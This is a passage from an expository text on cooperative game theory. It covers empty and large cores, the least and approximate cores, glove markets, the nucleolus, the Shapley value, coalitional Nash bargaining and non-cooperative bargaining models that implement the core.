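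Reputation is a more attractive cure, because it costs the firms nothing unless a contract breaks down. Guzzini and Palestrini assume that every broken contract makes a firm's later contracts more expensive, since potential partners trust it less. If this effect is large enough, an agreement among all three firms is stable once they reach it, though Guzzini and Palestrini can't be sure that they will.

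The legal rules also matter, since the core in the example is empty only when the factories have the right to pollute. Gonzalez and Marciano found that whether the core is empty depends on liability and rights more generally in three-player versions of the problem. In *The social cost problem, rights, and the (non)empty core*, Marciano (2019) shows that with one polluter and a set of victims, the core is non-empty if and only if the rights belong to the polluter or to all the victims together. No assignment of rights can both guarantee a core division that fully compensates the victims and prevent a single victim from vetoing an agreement among everyone else.

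### Charging coalitions for leaving

Coase's penalties suggest a way to measure how far a game is from having a nonempty core. At a = 9, a charge of 1 on any pair that leaves works like the lawyer's fee in the earlier example and puts (4, 4, 4) in the core. This is the only division in the core, because any other gives some pair less than 8. With a charge of less than 1, the core is still empty.

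The least core generalises this. Find the smallest charge e for which some division x of v(N) satisfies

x(S) ≥ v(S) − e for every coalition S smaller than the grand coalition.

The least core is the set of divisions that satisfy these inequalities at that smallest e. In the twelve-unit example, e = a − 8 if a is at least 4. The charge can be negative. At a = 6 it is −2, so every smaller coalition could ask for 2 more before the core became empty. If a is below 4, e stays at −4, because the inequalities also cover single players, and three players can't all receive more than 4 out of 12. The least core is still (4, 4, 4) when the charge is negative, so it can pick out one division even when the core is large. The nucleolus, which belongs to the next stage of the analysis, refines the least core further.

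In the factory example, a charge of about 667 on each pair is enough to make the core non-empty. The firms would then receive about 4,667, 9,667 and 25,667. Coase's penalties of 10,000 and 20,000 are fifteen and thirty times the necessary amount, which leaves a lot of room for error in the figures.

A subsidy can also make the core non-empty. Gonzalez and Grabisch define the smallest amount an outsider would have to add to the grand coalition's value to make the game balanced. At a = 9 it is 1.5, which gives each player 4.5. In the factory example it is 1,000. A charge is cheaper wherever a court can enforce it, because nobody pays the charge if it works, whereas the outsider has to pay the subsidy.

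In *Competition and the Core*, Telser (1996) applies the idea of a charge to markets. When a market's core is empty, he restores it by making firms pay to stay out of a central market, and he finds a limit on that payment. Firms avoid the payment by trading in the central market, which results in prices at which supply equals demand. Some economists also explain cartels as attempts to deal with an empty core.

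### Large numbers of players

An empty core often matters less as the number of players grows. *Cores of many-player games; nonemptiness and equal treatment* (Wooders, 2010) gives the example of a game where any two players can earn 1 together and a larger group can do no better than split into pairs. If the number of players n is even and greater than 2, the only division in the core gives everyone 1/2. If n is odd, one player is left over and will offer to replace someone for less than 1/2, so the core is empty.

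With an odd number of players, the total is (n − 1)/2, which is 1/2 less than the n/2 needed to give everyone 1/2. An equal division therefore gives each player 1/2 − 1/(2n). With three players, each receives 1/3, and a pair that leaves gains 1/6 per player. With 101 players, each receives about 0.495, and a pair that leaves gains about 0.005 per player, so the equal division is stable if leaving costs each player even 0.01.

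It matters that this charge is per head, because the least core's single charge for the whole coalition doesn't shrink toward zero in this game as players are added. Any n − 1 players can form all the possible pairs without the last player, so they can earn the entire total. Under the equal division they receive all of it except one share, which is nearly 1/2 even when there are many players. Wooders defines an approximate core with a charge of ε for each member of the departing coalition, so a coalition S with |S| members can block only if v(S) − ε|S| is more than its members receive.

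Wooders proves that a game with enough players has a non-empty approximate core for any positive ε, provided that relatively small groups can achieve almost all the gains from cooperation. The basic idea is to compensate the leftover players, which takes little from each of the others when the group is large. In an example from her 1994 chapter, four cooks can make a cake worth $10, and a cook alone can make nothing. With more than four cooks, the core is non-empty only when the number of cooks is a multiple of four, but at most three cooks are ever left over. If there are 403 cooks, they can bake 100 cakes and share the $1,000 equally. Each gets about $2.48, less than 2 cents below the $2.50 that each could earn by leaving in a team of four.

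The same example shows how scarcity affects the core. If there are more than enough helpers for the cooks, a cook gets $8 and a helper $1. If there are too many cooks, a cook gets $2.50 and a helper $3.75.

Having many players does not help make the core nonempty when only large groups are effective. Wooders describes a game in which two-thirds of the players can earn as much as everybody together, no matter how many there are. If the total is $1 per head, a departing two-thirds can have $1.50 each, so the shortfall stays at 50 cents per head as the number of players grows. Any coalition of more than half the players can also do better than an equal division. Even an approximate core is empty in this game unless leaving is very expensive.

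*On the nonemptiness of approximate cores of large games* (Allouch and Wooders, 2017) gives a new proof that approximate cores are nonempty in games with many players of a limited number of types, without assuming transferable utility. An analyst who finds an empty core in a large market can therefore often treat it as a small imperfection. This argument does not apply to a negotiation among three firms or seven governments.

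### Accepting smaller coalitions or weaker objections

An analyst can also drop the assumption that the grand coalition forms. Gonzalez and Grabisch describe two solutions that do this. One is the c-core, in which the players may split into whatever separate groups earn the most in total, then share that total so that no coalition can do better. This helps when separate groups would earn more in total than the grand coalition. Suppose that four players can earn 1 in any pair but nothing all together. The ordinary core is empty, but the c-core contains the division that gives each player 1/2. The c-core doesn't help at a = 9 in the twelve-unit example, because no split earns more than 12.

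The aspiration core, or d-core, goes further and lets players spread their time over overlapping coalitions, as in the story about balancing weights. It is never empty. At a = 9, each pair works together for half a unit of time and each player gets 4.5. Gonzalez and Grabisch point out that a player can't work in two pairs at once, so the three pairs have to take turns and the work takes 1.5 units of time. Each player earns 4.5 per unit of time worked but only 3 per unit of elapsed time, compared with 4 in the grand coalition. The solution is therefore reasonable for people who care about their hourly wage and have other things to do, but not for people who want the highest total income.

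Finally, the analyst can ignore objections that other players could answer, as Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler did when they defined the bargaining set in 1964. One player objects to another by proposing a better contract with a third party. The objection counts only if the second player can't respond with a contract that matches the third party's offer and preserves the second player's share.

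At a = 9, suppose the players have agreed on (4, 4, 4), and player 1 objects to player 2 by offering player 3 a payoff of 4.4 and keeping 4.6. Player 2 can offer player 3 the same 4.4 and keep 4.6, so the objection fails. The bargaining set excludes any unequal division of the 12, because the player with the smallest share can make the remaining player an offer that the player with the largest share can't match. If players 1 and 2 have formed a pair instead, the same reasoning supports 4.5 each and nothing for player 3. The bargaining set therefore gives one division for the grand coalition and one for each pair, but it doesn't predict which group will form.

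## Choosing among outcomes when the core is large

A core can also be too big to be useful. With two players, the only coalitions are each player alone and the pair, so the core conditions are just the definition of an imputation, and the core contains every imputation. In the signing game, every imputation was also a Nash equilibrium payoff. Of these equilibrium outcomes, the core rules out only the one with no agreement. HET Website's *Edgeworth's Conjecture* quotes Edgeworth's summary of the problem, "Contract without competition is indeterminate". Where two traders end up depends on their bargaining power and skill, which the coalition values leave out.

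### How much the core rules out

In the twelve-unit example, the core excludes every imputation that gives some player more than 12 − a. The imputations form a triangle, and those that give player 1 too much form a smaller triangle at the corner (12, 0, 0). Starting from that corner, player 1 has to give up a of his 12 units to get down to the cap. The small triangle's sides are therefore a/12 as long as the large one's, and its area is (a/12)² of the total. There are three such corners, and they do not overlap if a is at most 6, so the core's share of the imputations is

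1 − 3(a/12)².

When a is above 6, the corners overlap, and it is easier to measure what remains. If each player received the cap of 12 − a, the total would be 36 − 3a units, so the players must give back the 24 − 3a units that exceed the 12 available. The ways of dividing this reduction form a triangle with sides (24 − 3a)/12 times as long as those of the triangle for dividing 12 units. The share is the square of that ratio, ((8 − a)/4)².

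| Value of a pair, a | Core's share of the imputations | What one player can receive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | All | 0 to 12 |
| 3 | 13/16 | 0 to 9 |
| 6 | 1/4 | 0 to 6 |
| 7 | 1/16 | 2 to 5 |
| 8 | A single point | 4 |

An analyst who rejected Nash equilibrium because it allowed too many outcomes should object to the core at a = 3 for the same reason. The core does at least change with a, unlike the signing game's imputations. But it rules out only imputations that some smaller group could improve on by itself, so it rules out very little when smaller groups have poor alternatives.

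### Why more traders narrow the core

Edgeworth thought that competition would remove the indeterminacy. As more people join a market, each has more alternatives to any given deal, and the set of possible contracts shrinks towards the competitive equilibrium, where everybody trades at prices that make supply equal demand. Economists call this Edgeworth's conjecture.

The textbook chapter *The Edgeworth Conjecture* describes a two-person market. Ann owns 2.5 units of wheat and 0.5 of cloth, and Bob owns 0.5 of wheat and 2.5 of cloth. Each person's payoff is the square root of the product of their wheat and cloth. Without trade, each gets √1.25, or about 1.12. An efficient trade leaves each with as much wheat as cloth, and their payoffs then add up to 3. The core contains every such division that gives both at least 1.12, so Ann can get anything from 1.12 to 1.88.

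Suppose there is now a second trader identical to Ann and a second identical to Bob, and that each Ann gets 1.12 and each Bob gets 1.88. The two Anns and one Bob together own 5.5 units of wheat and 3.5 of cloth. If they trade only with each other, their payoffs can add up to √(5.5 × 3.5), or about 4.39, divided however they like. This is more than the 1.12 + 1.12 + 1.88 = 4.12 they now receive, so they block the outcome and leave out the other Bob. Ann could not do this when there was only one Bob.

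The calculation gives a cap on payoffs, like the cap of 12 − a in the twelve-unit example. Together, all four traders can earn 6 and any three of them can earn 4.39, so nobody can receive more than 1.61. The core narrows to payoffs between 1.39 and 1.61. With ten traders of each kind, the range is 1.48 to 1.52. As the number of traders grows, the range shrinks toward 1.5, the payoff each trader gets in the competitive equilibrium by swapping one unit of wheat for one of cloth.

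Copying the traders can remove outcomes from the core but cannot add any (Starr 2010). Any group that could block an outcome in the smaller market still exists in the larger one, and the larger market also allows groups with new mixtures of traders. Markets of different sizes can be compared because the core treats identical traders equally. If it did not, the worst-off traders of each kind could together block the outcome.

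Gerard Debreu and Herbert Scarf proved in 1963 that, under some conditions on tastes, only the competitive equilibria stay in the core however many copies there are of each type of trader. Their result holds for any fixed number of goods and types. Aumann (1964), in *Markets with a Continuum of Traders*, objected that this requires many traders of each type, while real traders rarely have the same tastes and possessions. He assumed instead that there are as many traders as points on a line, all possibly different, so that no individual can influence the market. The core then equals the set of competitive equilibria, which is not generally true when the number of traders is finite.

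Aumann compared his infinite set of traders to the way physicists treat a fluid as continuous, but he noted that the comparison fails in a market where some participants are individually important, such as General Motors. Convergence is therefore a good answer to the objection that the core contains many outcomes when the market is one like wheat, but it does not help with a cartel of three firms. It is still an advantage over Nash equilibrium, because adding players does not narrow the set of equilibria in the signing game.

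### The glove market

Competitive equilibria can themselves span a wide range, as in the standard example of a glove market. Some traders each own one left glove, and the others each own one right glove. A matched pair sells for 12 and a single glove is worth nothing, so a coalition earns 12 times the number of pairs it can make.

Suppose there are 1,000 right gloves and 1,001 left gloves, and each pair earns 12. Without any one of the left-glove owners, the others can still make 1,000 pairs, so no left-glove owner can receive more than 0 in the core. A right-glove owner and a left-glove owner can earn 12 together, so each right-glove owner must receive 12. This is the only outcome in the core, and it would be the same with a million pairs and one spare left glove.

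If the spare glove is lost, the core changes. Every left-right pair must receive at least 12, and the market earns exactly 12 per pair, so each pair receives exactly 12. All left-glove owners must therefore get the same amount p, and all right-glove owners 12 − p, where p can be anything from 0 to 12. Adding equal numbers of left- and right-glove owners doesn't narrow this range, because supply equals demand at every one of these prices. *The core and the bargaining set in glove-market games* (Apartsin and Holzman, 2003) shows that when each trader owns a single glove, the core and the competitive outcomes are the same at every market size.

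There is an argument for the result that one spare left glove among 2,001 gloves leaves about a thousand people with nothing, though it may seem implausible. A left-glove owner without a buyer earns 0 and will accept any positive price. If left gloves are selling for 6, he can offer his for 5, which leaves another owner without a buyer, and the price keeps falling.

The first step of that process is weak, however. Suppose everybody agrees to give the right-glove owners 6 each and divide the rest among the left-glove owners, who get about 5.994 each. Ray gives this division as the egalitarian solution for the market, in which each group shares as equally as it can without driving anybody out. A pair that leaves gains about 0.006 in total. If each person loses even a hundredth of a unit by leaving, nobody leaves, and the division is in the approximate core described earlier. The core's extreme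 outcome therefore depends on somebody leaving for a very small gain.

The left-glove owners could also sign a contract to sell only as a group. The core does not account for this, because the left-glove owners earn 0 without the right-glove owners and so cannot block anything. But if a court enforces their contract, the right-glove owners face a single seller, and in the core of the resulting market each right-glove owner can receive anything from 0 to 12. The assumption that any group can sign a binding agreement thus undermines the prediction derived from it. *Formation of Cartels in Glove Markets and the Modiclus* (Rosenmüller and Sudhölter, 2002) studies a solution called the modiclus, in which each side forms a cartel and bargains through representatives. Under the modiclus, the owners of the plentiful glove also receive something.

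In the laboratory, the cartel seems to be the less serious worry. *An experiment on a core controversy* (Yan, Friedman and Munro, 2016) tested the example with one extra trader under several sets of trading rules. Successful collusion was fairly rare and became rarer over time, even under rules that made it easier. The scarcer side typically got a disproportionate share of the gains, which is the direction the core predicts.

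The prediction is much harder to accept when traders own several gloves each. In Postlewaite and Rosenthal's 1974 example, traders 1 and 2 own two left gloves each, and traders 3, 4 and 5 own one right glove each. They can make three pairs, worth 36 in total. Suppose traders 1 and 2 get 3 each and the others get 10 each. Trader 1 and two right-glove owners then receive 23 together but could earn 24 by making two pairs on their own, so they leave. Adding up the conditions under which no such group gains by leaving shows that trader 1 must get at least twice as much as trader 2, and trader 2 at least twice as much as trader 1. Both therefore get 0, and the right-glove owners get 12 each.

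Michael Maschler argued in 1976 that traders 1 and 2 are not as helpless as their core payoff of zero implies. Without trader 1, the other four can make only two pairs, so he adds 12 to the total and is unlikely to settle for nothing. Although there are more left gloves than right gloves, both left-glove owners are needed to make all three pairs. Oddly, if the three right-glove owners merge into one trader, the core allows them any amount from 12 to 36, although they were certain of 36 when they were separate.

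Maschler preferred the bargaining set, which ignores objections that other players can answer. Here it runs from the core outcome to the opposite extreme, where traders 1 and 2 get 18 each. His argument does not carry over to the market with 1,001 left gloves, because the other traders there could do without any one left-glove owner. Apartsin and Holzman show that the bargaining set equals the core whenever each trader owns one glove. They also found that when Maschler's example is copied, the bargaining set includes the whole range if the number of copies is odd. If the number is even, the core outcome is the only one in the set that treats identical traders alike. They describe this as disturbing, and it is at least as strange as the core's sensitivity to a spare glove.

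### Picking one division

An analyst who needs a single outcome from a large core has to add a rule for choosing one. In the twelve-unit example with a ≤ 8, the rules below all give (4, 4, 4), because they give different answers only when the players' positions differ. Suppose that the three players can still earn 12 together, but players 1 and 2 can earn 9 as a pair and every other smaller coalition earns 0. The core then contains every imputation in which player 3 gets at most 3.

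**The nucleolus**, which David Schmeidler introduced in 1969, is a refinement of the least core. A coalition's surplus is what its members receive minus what they could earn by leaving. The nucleolus makes the smallest surplus as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on. In the example, the pair's surplus is 3 − x₃ and player 3's is x₃, so the smaller of the two is largest when x₃ = 1.5. Players 1 and 2 could still divide the other 10.5 unequally, but the next round of comparisons gives them 5.25 each. If the core is non-empty, the nucleolus is always in it, because no surplus is negative in a core division and the smallest surplus in the nucleolus is at least as large.

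The extra assumption is that a unit of surplus counts the same for every coalition, whatever its size. If the analyst measured surplus per member instead, player 3 would get 1 rather than 1.5. The definition of the core gives no reason to prefer either measure.

**The Shapley value** pays each player the average of what they add when the players arrive one at a time, with every order of arrival equally likely. Player 3 adds 3 when he comes last, which happens a third of the time, and otherwise adds nothing, so he gets 1 and the others get 5.5 each. In a convex game, each order of arrival gives a corner of the core, so the Shapley value, which is the average of these corners, lies inside the core. *On Bargaining Sets of Convex NTU Games* adds that in convex games the core is also the only stable set and equals the bargaining set. Other solutions agree with the core most in convex games, but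 these games also tend to have large cores. Whenever the twelve-unit example is convex, its core covers at least a quarter of the imputations.

Outside convex games, the Shapley value can lie outside the core. Suppose one player owns a right glove, two others each own a left glove, and a pair is worth 12. If the players arrive in random order, the right-glove owner adds 12 unless she arrives first, so the Shapley value gives her 8 and the others 2 each. The core gives her all 12. The Shapley value pays players the average of what they would add across every possible order, including orders that will never happen, which is easier to defend as fair than as a prediction. The conflict disappears in markets with a continuum of traders, where *Values of Markets with a Continuum of Traders* (Aumann, 1975) showed that the Shapley value gives the competitive allocations, which are also the core allocations.

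**The coalitional Nash solution** extends Nash's 1950 theory of bargaining, which is separate from Nash equilibrium. For two players, Nash defined each player's gain as their payoff minus what they would get if talks failed, and chose the division with the largest product of gains. In *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games*, Vohra and Ray (2025) maximise the same product over the outcomes that no coalition can block. If every division of a coalition's value counts as a threat, these outcomes are the core, and the solution in the example is (4.5, 4.5, 3). This is the most equal division that keeps players 1 and 2 from leaving.

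A coalition's alternative affects this solution only if it is good enough to make the coalition leave. If players 1 and 2 could earn 6 together instead of 9, the solution would be (4, 4, 4), because they already receive 8 together. The 6 would still raise their payoffs under the nucleolus, which would be (4.5, 4.5, 3), and under the Shapley value, which would be (5, 5, 2).

Vohra and Ray derive their rule from Nash's axioms, adapted to coalitions, and a new one, the expansion axiom. Suppose only two outcomes are possible, nobody can block either, and the rule selects the first. The axiom requires that the rule still select the first outcome after some increase in payoffs that multiplies each player's payoffs by a factor greater than 1 and leaves the coalitions' threats unchanged. Vohra and Ray call the axiom natural and weak, but the conclusion that what coalitions could earn matters only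 when it binds depends on it. They construct another rule that satisfies all the other axioms and subtracts part of what coalitions could earn. Giving every player equal weight requires a further assumption, symmetry.

In the second half of their paper, Vohra and Ray require a departing coalition to divide its value by the same rule as everybody else. Players 1 and 2 can then threaten to leave only with 4.5 each, and giving one of them 4.5 is enough to stop it. These are the results for the example and for the three-person glove market:

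| Rule | Players 1, 2 and 3 | Right glove, left glove, left glove |
|---|---|---|
| Core | Player 3 gets at most 3 | (12, 0, 0) |
| Nucleolus | (5.25, 5.25, 1.5) | (12, 0, 0) |
| Shapley value | (5.5, 5.5, 1) | (8, 2, 2) |
| Coalitional Nash, any threat | (4.5, 4.5, 3) | (12, 0, 0) |
| Coalitional Nash, threats by the same rule | (4.5, 3.75, 3.75) or (3.75, 4.5, 3.75) | (6, 3, 3) |

The last version has a solution whenever the grand coalition can earn at least as much as any two separate groups, even if the core is empty. In the twelve-unit example at a = 9, it gives 4.5 each to two players and 3 to the third. Vohra and Ray interpret it as a practical form of egalitarianism, where people share as equally as they can without causing a group to leave.

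The drawback is that the solution can lie outside the core when the core is not empty. At (4.5, 3.75, 3.75), players 1 and 2 together receive 8.25, but both would gain from signing a contract for 9 that pays them 4.875 and 4.125. Only the requirement that a pair split its earnings equally prevents this. That requirement may be realistic among people who share a strong norm of equal division. When players are free to write any contract, as the argument for the core assumes, the analyst should use the version that allows any threat.

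## Checking the core against explicit models of bargaining

The coalitional Nash solution picks one outcome from the core, but like the core it doesn't specify who makes the offers, who hears them or what happens after a refusal. Following the Nash program here means writing a negotiation game that specifies these details and checking whether its equilibria are core outcomes. Nash's own example was his 1953 paper on two-person bargaining, in which a list of axioms and a model of negotiation led to the same answer. Serrano quotes him on the two methods: "Each helps to justify and clarify the other."

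Nash's model was a demand game. Suppose two players have 12 units to share, and each names an amount without seeing the other's demand. If the demands add up to 12 or less, both players get what they asked for, and otherwise both get nothing. Any two demands that add up to exactly 12 are a Nash equilibrium, and so is the case where both players demand all 12 and get nothing. The signing game has the same problem.

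Nash then made the players slightly unsure how much there was to share. A player who asks for a little more gains a little if the demands still fit, but makes it more likely that they don't. The extra risk is the same whichever player raises their demand, but the player with the larger demand has more to lose. If the possible amounts are spread smoothly and each player values every unit equally, the two demands must therefore be equal in equilibrium. As the uncertainty shrinks, the equilibrium approaches 6 each, the same split that Nash's axioms give.

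Deriving the core from such a game is harder because the core depends on what groups can do. In the signing game, the core outcomes were the strong equilibria, but strong equilibrium assumes that groups can change their strategies together. Huang and Sjöström (2002) therefore doubt, in *R-core Implementation*, that strong equilibrium gives the core a truly non-cooperative basis. A more convincing model would lead to the core even though each player decides alone.

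### Perry and Reny's continuous-time model

Perry and Reny (1994), in *A Noncooperative View of Coalition Formation and the Core*, designed a game with transferable utility to match the usual story behind the core as closely as possible. Its main rules are:

- Time is continuous. At any moment a player can make a proposal, accept the current one, stay quiet or leave.
- A proposal names a coalition and a division of its value. Only one proposal is open at a time, and any player can replace it with a new one.
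- A proposal becomes binding when every member of the coalition has accepted it. The members can later change the division or bring in more players, but only if they all agree.
- If one member of a binding coalition leaves, the whole coalition leaves with its agreed payoffs. Players who never leave get what they would earn alone.

Players must also stay quiet for a short time before and after each move, so the others can always react. Perry and Reny chose continuous time because it captures what they saw as an essential feature of the core, that "there is always time to reject a noncore proposal".

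They considered subgame-perfect equilibria in stationary strategies. Here this means that a player's action depends only on which proposal is open and for how long, who has accepted it, which contracts are binding and who is still present. Huang and Sjöström state the result in two parts:

1. If the game is superadditive, every stationary equilibrium gives a core outcome.
2. If the game is also totally balanced, every core outcome is the result of some stationary equilibrium.

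A game is totally balanced if it has a non-empty core and so does the smaller game among the members of any coalition. Shapley and Shubik showed that these are the games that arise from markets.

To see why the first part holds, suppose a stationary equilibrium of the twelve-unit example at a = 6 led to (8, 2, 2). Player 2 could propose a contract with player 3 that pays them 3 each, and accept it himself. Player 3 could then accept and leave at once with 3. She would refuse only if she expected more from some other proposal, such as an offer of 4 from player 1. But she could have made that proposal herself at the start, and because stationary strategies ignore how a proposal came about, the others would have reacted in the same way and she would not have ended up with 2. She therefore accepts, player 2 gains, and (8, 2, 2) cannot be an equilibrium outcome. In larger coalitions, the same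 reasoning applies first to the last member to accept, then to the one before, and so on.

For the second part, the players need strategies that lead to a given core outcome, such as (4, 4, 4). In Huang and Sjöström's version of the proof, all the players propose the division at time 1, accept it at time 2 and leave at time 3. Player 1 could try to sign with player 2 instead, but a pair earns only 6, so one of them would get less than 4.

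At a = 9 the core is empty, so by the first part there is no stationary equilibrium. The same game shows why the second part needs total balancedness. Suppose a fourth player joins who adds nothing to any smaller coalition, but all four players together earn 16. The core of this larger game is not empty, since it contains (4.5, 4.5, 4.5, 2.5). However, if player 4 leaves by itself, the other three play the original game, which has no stationary equilibrium. Subgame perfection requires equilibrium play after this move too, so the four-player game has no stationary equilibrium either.

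### Serrano and Vohra's two-stage model

In *Non-cooperative implementation of the core*, Serrano and Vohra (1997) obtained the core without restricting players to stationary strategies, and for general economies rather than only games with transferable utility. Platt, and Huang and Sjöström, describe the two stages.

In the first stage, all players simultaneously name a division and an order of the players. If they all name the same division, it becomes the status quo. Otherwise, each player falls back on what they could earn alone. The rules apply the named orders one after another, like successive shuffles of a pack of cards, to decide who moves first in the second stage. Any player can move first by naming the right order, whatever orders the others name.

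In the second stage, the first player can propose a contract to any coalition that includes him. The other members respond in turn. If they all accept, the coalition gets what it agreed to and the outsiders earn what they can alone. If anyone refuses, the status quo stands.

Suppose the status quo at a = 6 is (8, 2, 2). Player 2 can change his shuffle so that he moves first, then offer player 3 a contract that pays each of them 3. Player 3 accepts because she gets only 2 if she refuses, and the rules don't let player 1 make her a better offer. If the status quo is (4, 4, 4), any contract that pays the proposer more must pay another member less than 4, and that member refuses. Serrano and Vohra proved that the subgame-perfect outcomes are exactly the core allocations.

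If the members answered at the same time, two of them might both refuse a good contract because each expected the other to refuse, much as the players in the signing game can get stuck without an agreement. When they answer in turn, the last member knows that accepting will bring the contract into force.

### A broker and competing employers

In two other models, players get a price or a wage for joining a coalition. In Serrano's 1995 model, a random draw makes one player the broker, who lists a price for each player. The prices must add up to no more than the grand coalition can earn. The other players respond in turn. Each can accept their own price, or decline it and try to buy a coalition of other players at the listed prices. The broker ends up with the remaining players.

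Suppose player 1 is the broker at a = 6 and lists prices of 2 each for players 2 and 3, hoping to keep 8. Player 2 can decline, buy player 3 for 2 and keep 4 of the 6 that the pair earns. To prevent this, player 1 has to offer the other two a total of at least 6. That leaves him at most 6, which is also the most any player can receive in the core. Because the broker has this advantage, a given way of choosing the broker may lead to only part of the core. Serrano obtains the whole core by varying each player's probability of becoming the broker. He also assumes that players accept their price when declining would earn them the same amount.

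In David Pérez-Castrillo's 1994 model, outsiders compete to hire the players. Each employer announces a wage for every player, and then the employers choose their teams in a fixed order. An employer must hire any player to whom they alone offered the highest wage, and can choose whether to hire a player when there is a tie. Each employer earns the value of their team minus its wages. Wages of (8, 2, 2) can't be an equilibrium when a = 6, because an employer could profit by hiring only players 2 and 3, paying 4 for a team worth 6. In equilibrium, all the employers offer the same wages and make no profit. If the game is superadditive, the possible equilibrium wages are exactly the core.

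### What the models have in common

Platt compares these models and several others, and asks what stops an outsider from spoiling a coalition's agreement. He finds three kinds of protection:

- **No chance to interrupt.** In Serrano and Vohra's game, only the members of the proposed coalition can act after a proposal. Many models in which players take turns to make offers have the same rule within each round.
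- **No harm to outsiders.** Players who accept the broker's price receive it whichever coalition they join, and Pérez-Castrillo's players get the highest wage whoever hires them.
- **No offers that depend on the past.** Perry and Reny let outsiders interrupt at any time, but stationary strategies prevent them from making an offer only because somebody else has made one.

Platt shows that without such protection, as in a model by Roger Lagunoff, an outcome outside the core can survive. He concludes that because the core doesn't depend on what happens to the people a coalition leaves behind, a bargaining model has to keep them from influencing the result.

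The models also have to deal with the advantage of making the first offer, because otherwise the equilibria may include only the core outcomes that favour the proposer. Serrano notes that designers have addressed this by choosing the proposer at random, restricting attention to stationary strategies, or letting somebody outside the game make the proposals.

### What stationarity removes

In Perry and Reny's model, equilibrium behaviour must depend only on the current situation, not on the history that led to it. Each player can still consider breaking this pattern while expecting everyone else to follow it, but must gain nothing by doing so.

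Without stationarity, player 1 could defend (8, 2, 2) with a conditional threat. Suppose he plans to offer player 3 a contract that pays 4 to her and 2 to him, but only if player 2 has first tried to sign with her. The plan makes sense for him because he would get 0 if the other two left. Player 2 expects to lose player 3 to the better offer, so he doesn't approach her. Player 3 would prefer 4 to 2, but if she suggests the same contract at the start, player 1 refuses because he expects 8. Stationarity rules this out because if player 1 would accept the contract after player 2's attempt, he must also accept it at the start.

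It also removes the rewards for refusing an offer, which depended on the players remembering who had departed from the plan. In the earlier game of unanimous three-player bargaining, those rewards made every division an equilibrium.

People remember offers, and they often treat somebody who tried to exclude them differently afterwards, which stationarity rules out. One argument for the assumption is that a refused offer doesn't change what any coalition can earn, so it shouldn't affect what the players do next. Platt finds the assumption particularly hard to accept for legislatures, where negotiations are informal and members can suggest alternatives at any time. A member who would lose from a new majority could keep luring away its supporters, so a law could stay in force for years without being in the core.

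Stationarity is hard to do without, however. Platt reports that Akira Okada and Eyal Winter studied games in which players take turns making proposals, and found that such games lead to the core only under a more general version of stationarity. Serrano and Vohra avoid stationarity by allowing only one objection, to which nobody outside the coalition can reply. This assumption is also strong, and it is less natural when negotiators have time to make counteroffers. Analysts should then probably start from Perry and Reny's model and ask whether the players are likely to make threats based on past offers.

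### How much a bargaining model proves

Finding a game whose equilibria match a given solution is easy if the rules can be anything. Serrano describes a trivial mechanism that Bergin and Duggan formalized in 1999. Suppose an analyst wants to support the divisions of 12 that give player 1 at least 10. The rules could be that if all players name the same division from this set, they receive it, and otherwise everyone gets a bad outcome. Every division in the set is then an equilibrium outcome. The same method works for any other set, so it gives no reason to favour this one.

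A result is therefore more informative when the rules resemble real bargaining and don't refer to the solution the analyst hopes to find. Serrano also prefers rules that don't depend on the coalition values, because whoever designs a negotiation may not know them. He judges a result partly by how many games it covers.

Small changes in the rules can also produce outcomes outside the core. In Serrano's example, three players can earn 60 together, player 1 can earn 54 with either of the others, and every other coalition earns 0. In a game by Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell, a randomly chosen player proposes a division to everybody still in the game. In the simplest version, the proposer drops out if anyone refuses, and the others continue.

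- If player 1 proposes, he can keep all 60, because players 2 and 3 earn nothing without him.
- If player 2 proposes, a refusal would leave players 1 and 3 to share 54. He has to offer them 27 each, and keeps 6.
- If player 3 proposes, she also keeps 6 and gives the others 27 each.

On average player 1 gets 38 and the others get 11 each, which is the Shapley value. Players 1 and 2 together get 49 but could earn 54 as a pair, so the outcome is outside the core. They can't sign as a pair because the rules allow this only after the third player has dropped out. Hart and Mas-Colell's result, like Perry and Reny's, uses stationary strategies, so the main difference is that Perry and Reny let any group sign at any time. The argument for the core assumed this freedom, and the comparison shows that the core depends on it.

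The results also depend on the kind of game. Moldovanu and Winter (1994), in *Core implementation and increasing returns to scale for cooperation*, found that a simple set of bargaining rules leads to the core exactly in games with increasing returns to scale for cooperation, a condition on how the gains grow as coalitions get larger.

To handle externalities, Huang and Sjöström adapted Perry and Reny's game to the recursive core in 2002. Players propose percentage shares instead of amounts, and nobody is paid until everybody has left, because the coalitions don't know what they have earned until then. The stationary equilibria always give outcomes in the recursive core. But in 2010 they showed that games of this type can fail when merging lowers the total that two groups earn, as it does in the three-firm market. A coalition that has signed can't split up again, so its contract can change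 which other coalitions the remaining players want to form. They solved this by starting from Serrano and Vohra's game instead. If a coalition leaves, the outsiders play a smaller version of the same game among themselves. The new game gives the recursive core without requiring stationary strategies.

Theorists disagree about how much weight to put on such results. In a discussion-paper version of his article with Perry, Reny (1992) argued that the core would lose much of its appeal if nobody could give it a non-cooperative foundation. Serrano is reluctant to use the word "foundation" because it suggests a robustness that detailed bargaining models often lack. He thinks a solution's axioms deserve the name more. For the core, Serrano's caution seems right. Perry and Reny's theorem answers one doubt about the core by showing that self-interested individuals can reach core outcomes without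 acting as a group. But an analyst who applies the theorem to a real negotiation still has to check that its rules and strategies are realistic.

Serrano (2020), in *Sixty-Seven Years of the Nash Program*, counted 69 papers in the program from 2006 to mid-2020, more of them about Nash's bargaining solution than about any other. He lists a 2010 paper by Olivier Compte and Philippe Jehiel among the results on the core. They derived the coalitional Nash solution from a model of bargaining with costly delay, provided that an efficient stationary equilibrium exists. In a 2017 model by Marco Rogna, coalitions dissolve after partial disagreements, which leads to outcomes near the centre of the core. Theorists have also extended Serrano and Vohra's game to players with private information, whose offers can reveal what they know.

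Serrano's 2020 survey also mentions a criticism by Vicente Salas-Fumás, who thinks researchers in the program give too little attention to the costs of bargaining. Serrano asks how these procedures would perform in laboratories and in practice, and whether real negotiators could be persuaded to adopt them. He suggests, for example, that every European Union country could prepare a plan for joint funding, knowing that a random draw would decide whose plan the others vote on. Each country would then have a reason to write a plan that the others accept.

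## Objections from non-cooperative game theory

Perry and Reny's game and Serrano and Vohra's game lead to the core because their rules, or the strategies they allow, keep outsiders from interfering when a coalition leaves. Many non-cooperative theorists doubt that real outsiders are so passive. They have also objected that the core assumes everybody joins one coalition and doesn't account for what happens after a coalition leaves or who makes the offers.

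### Outsiders who fight back

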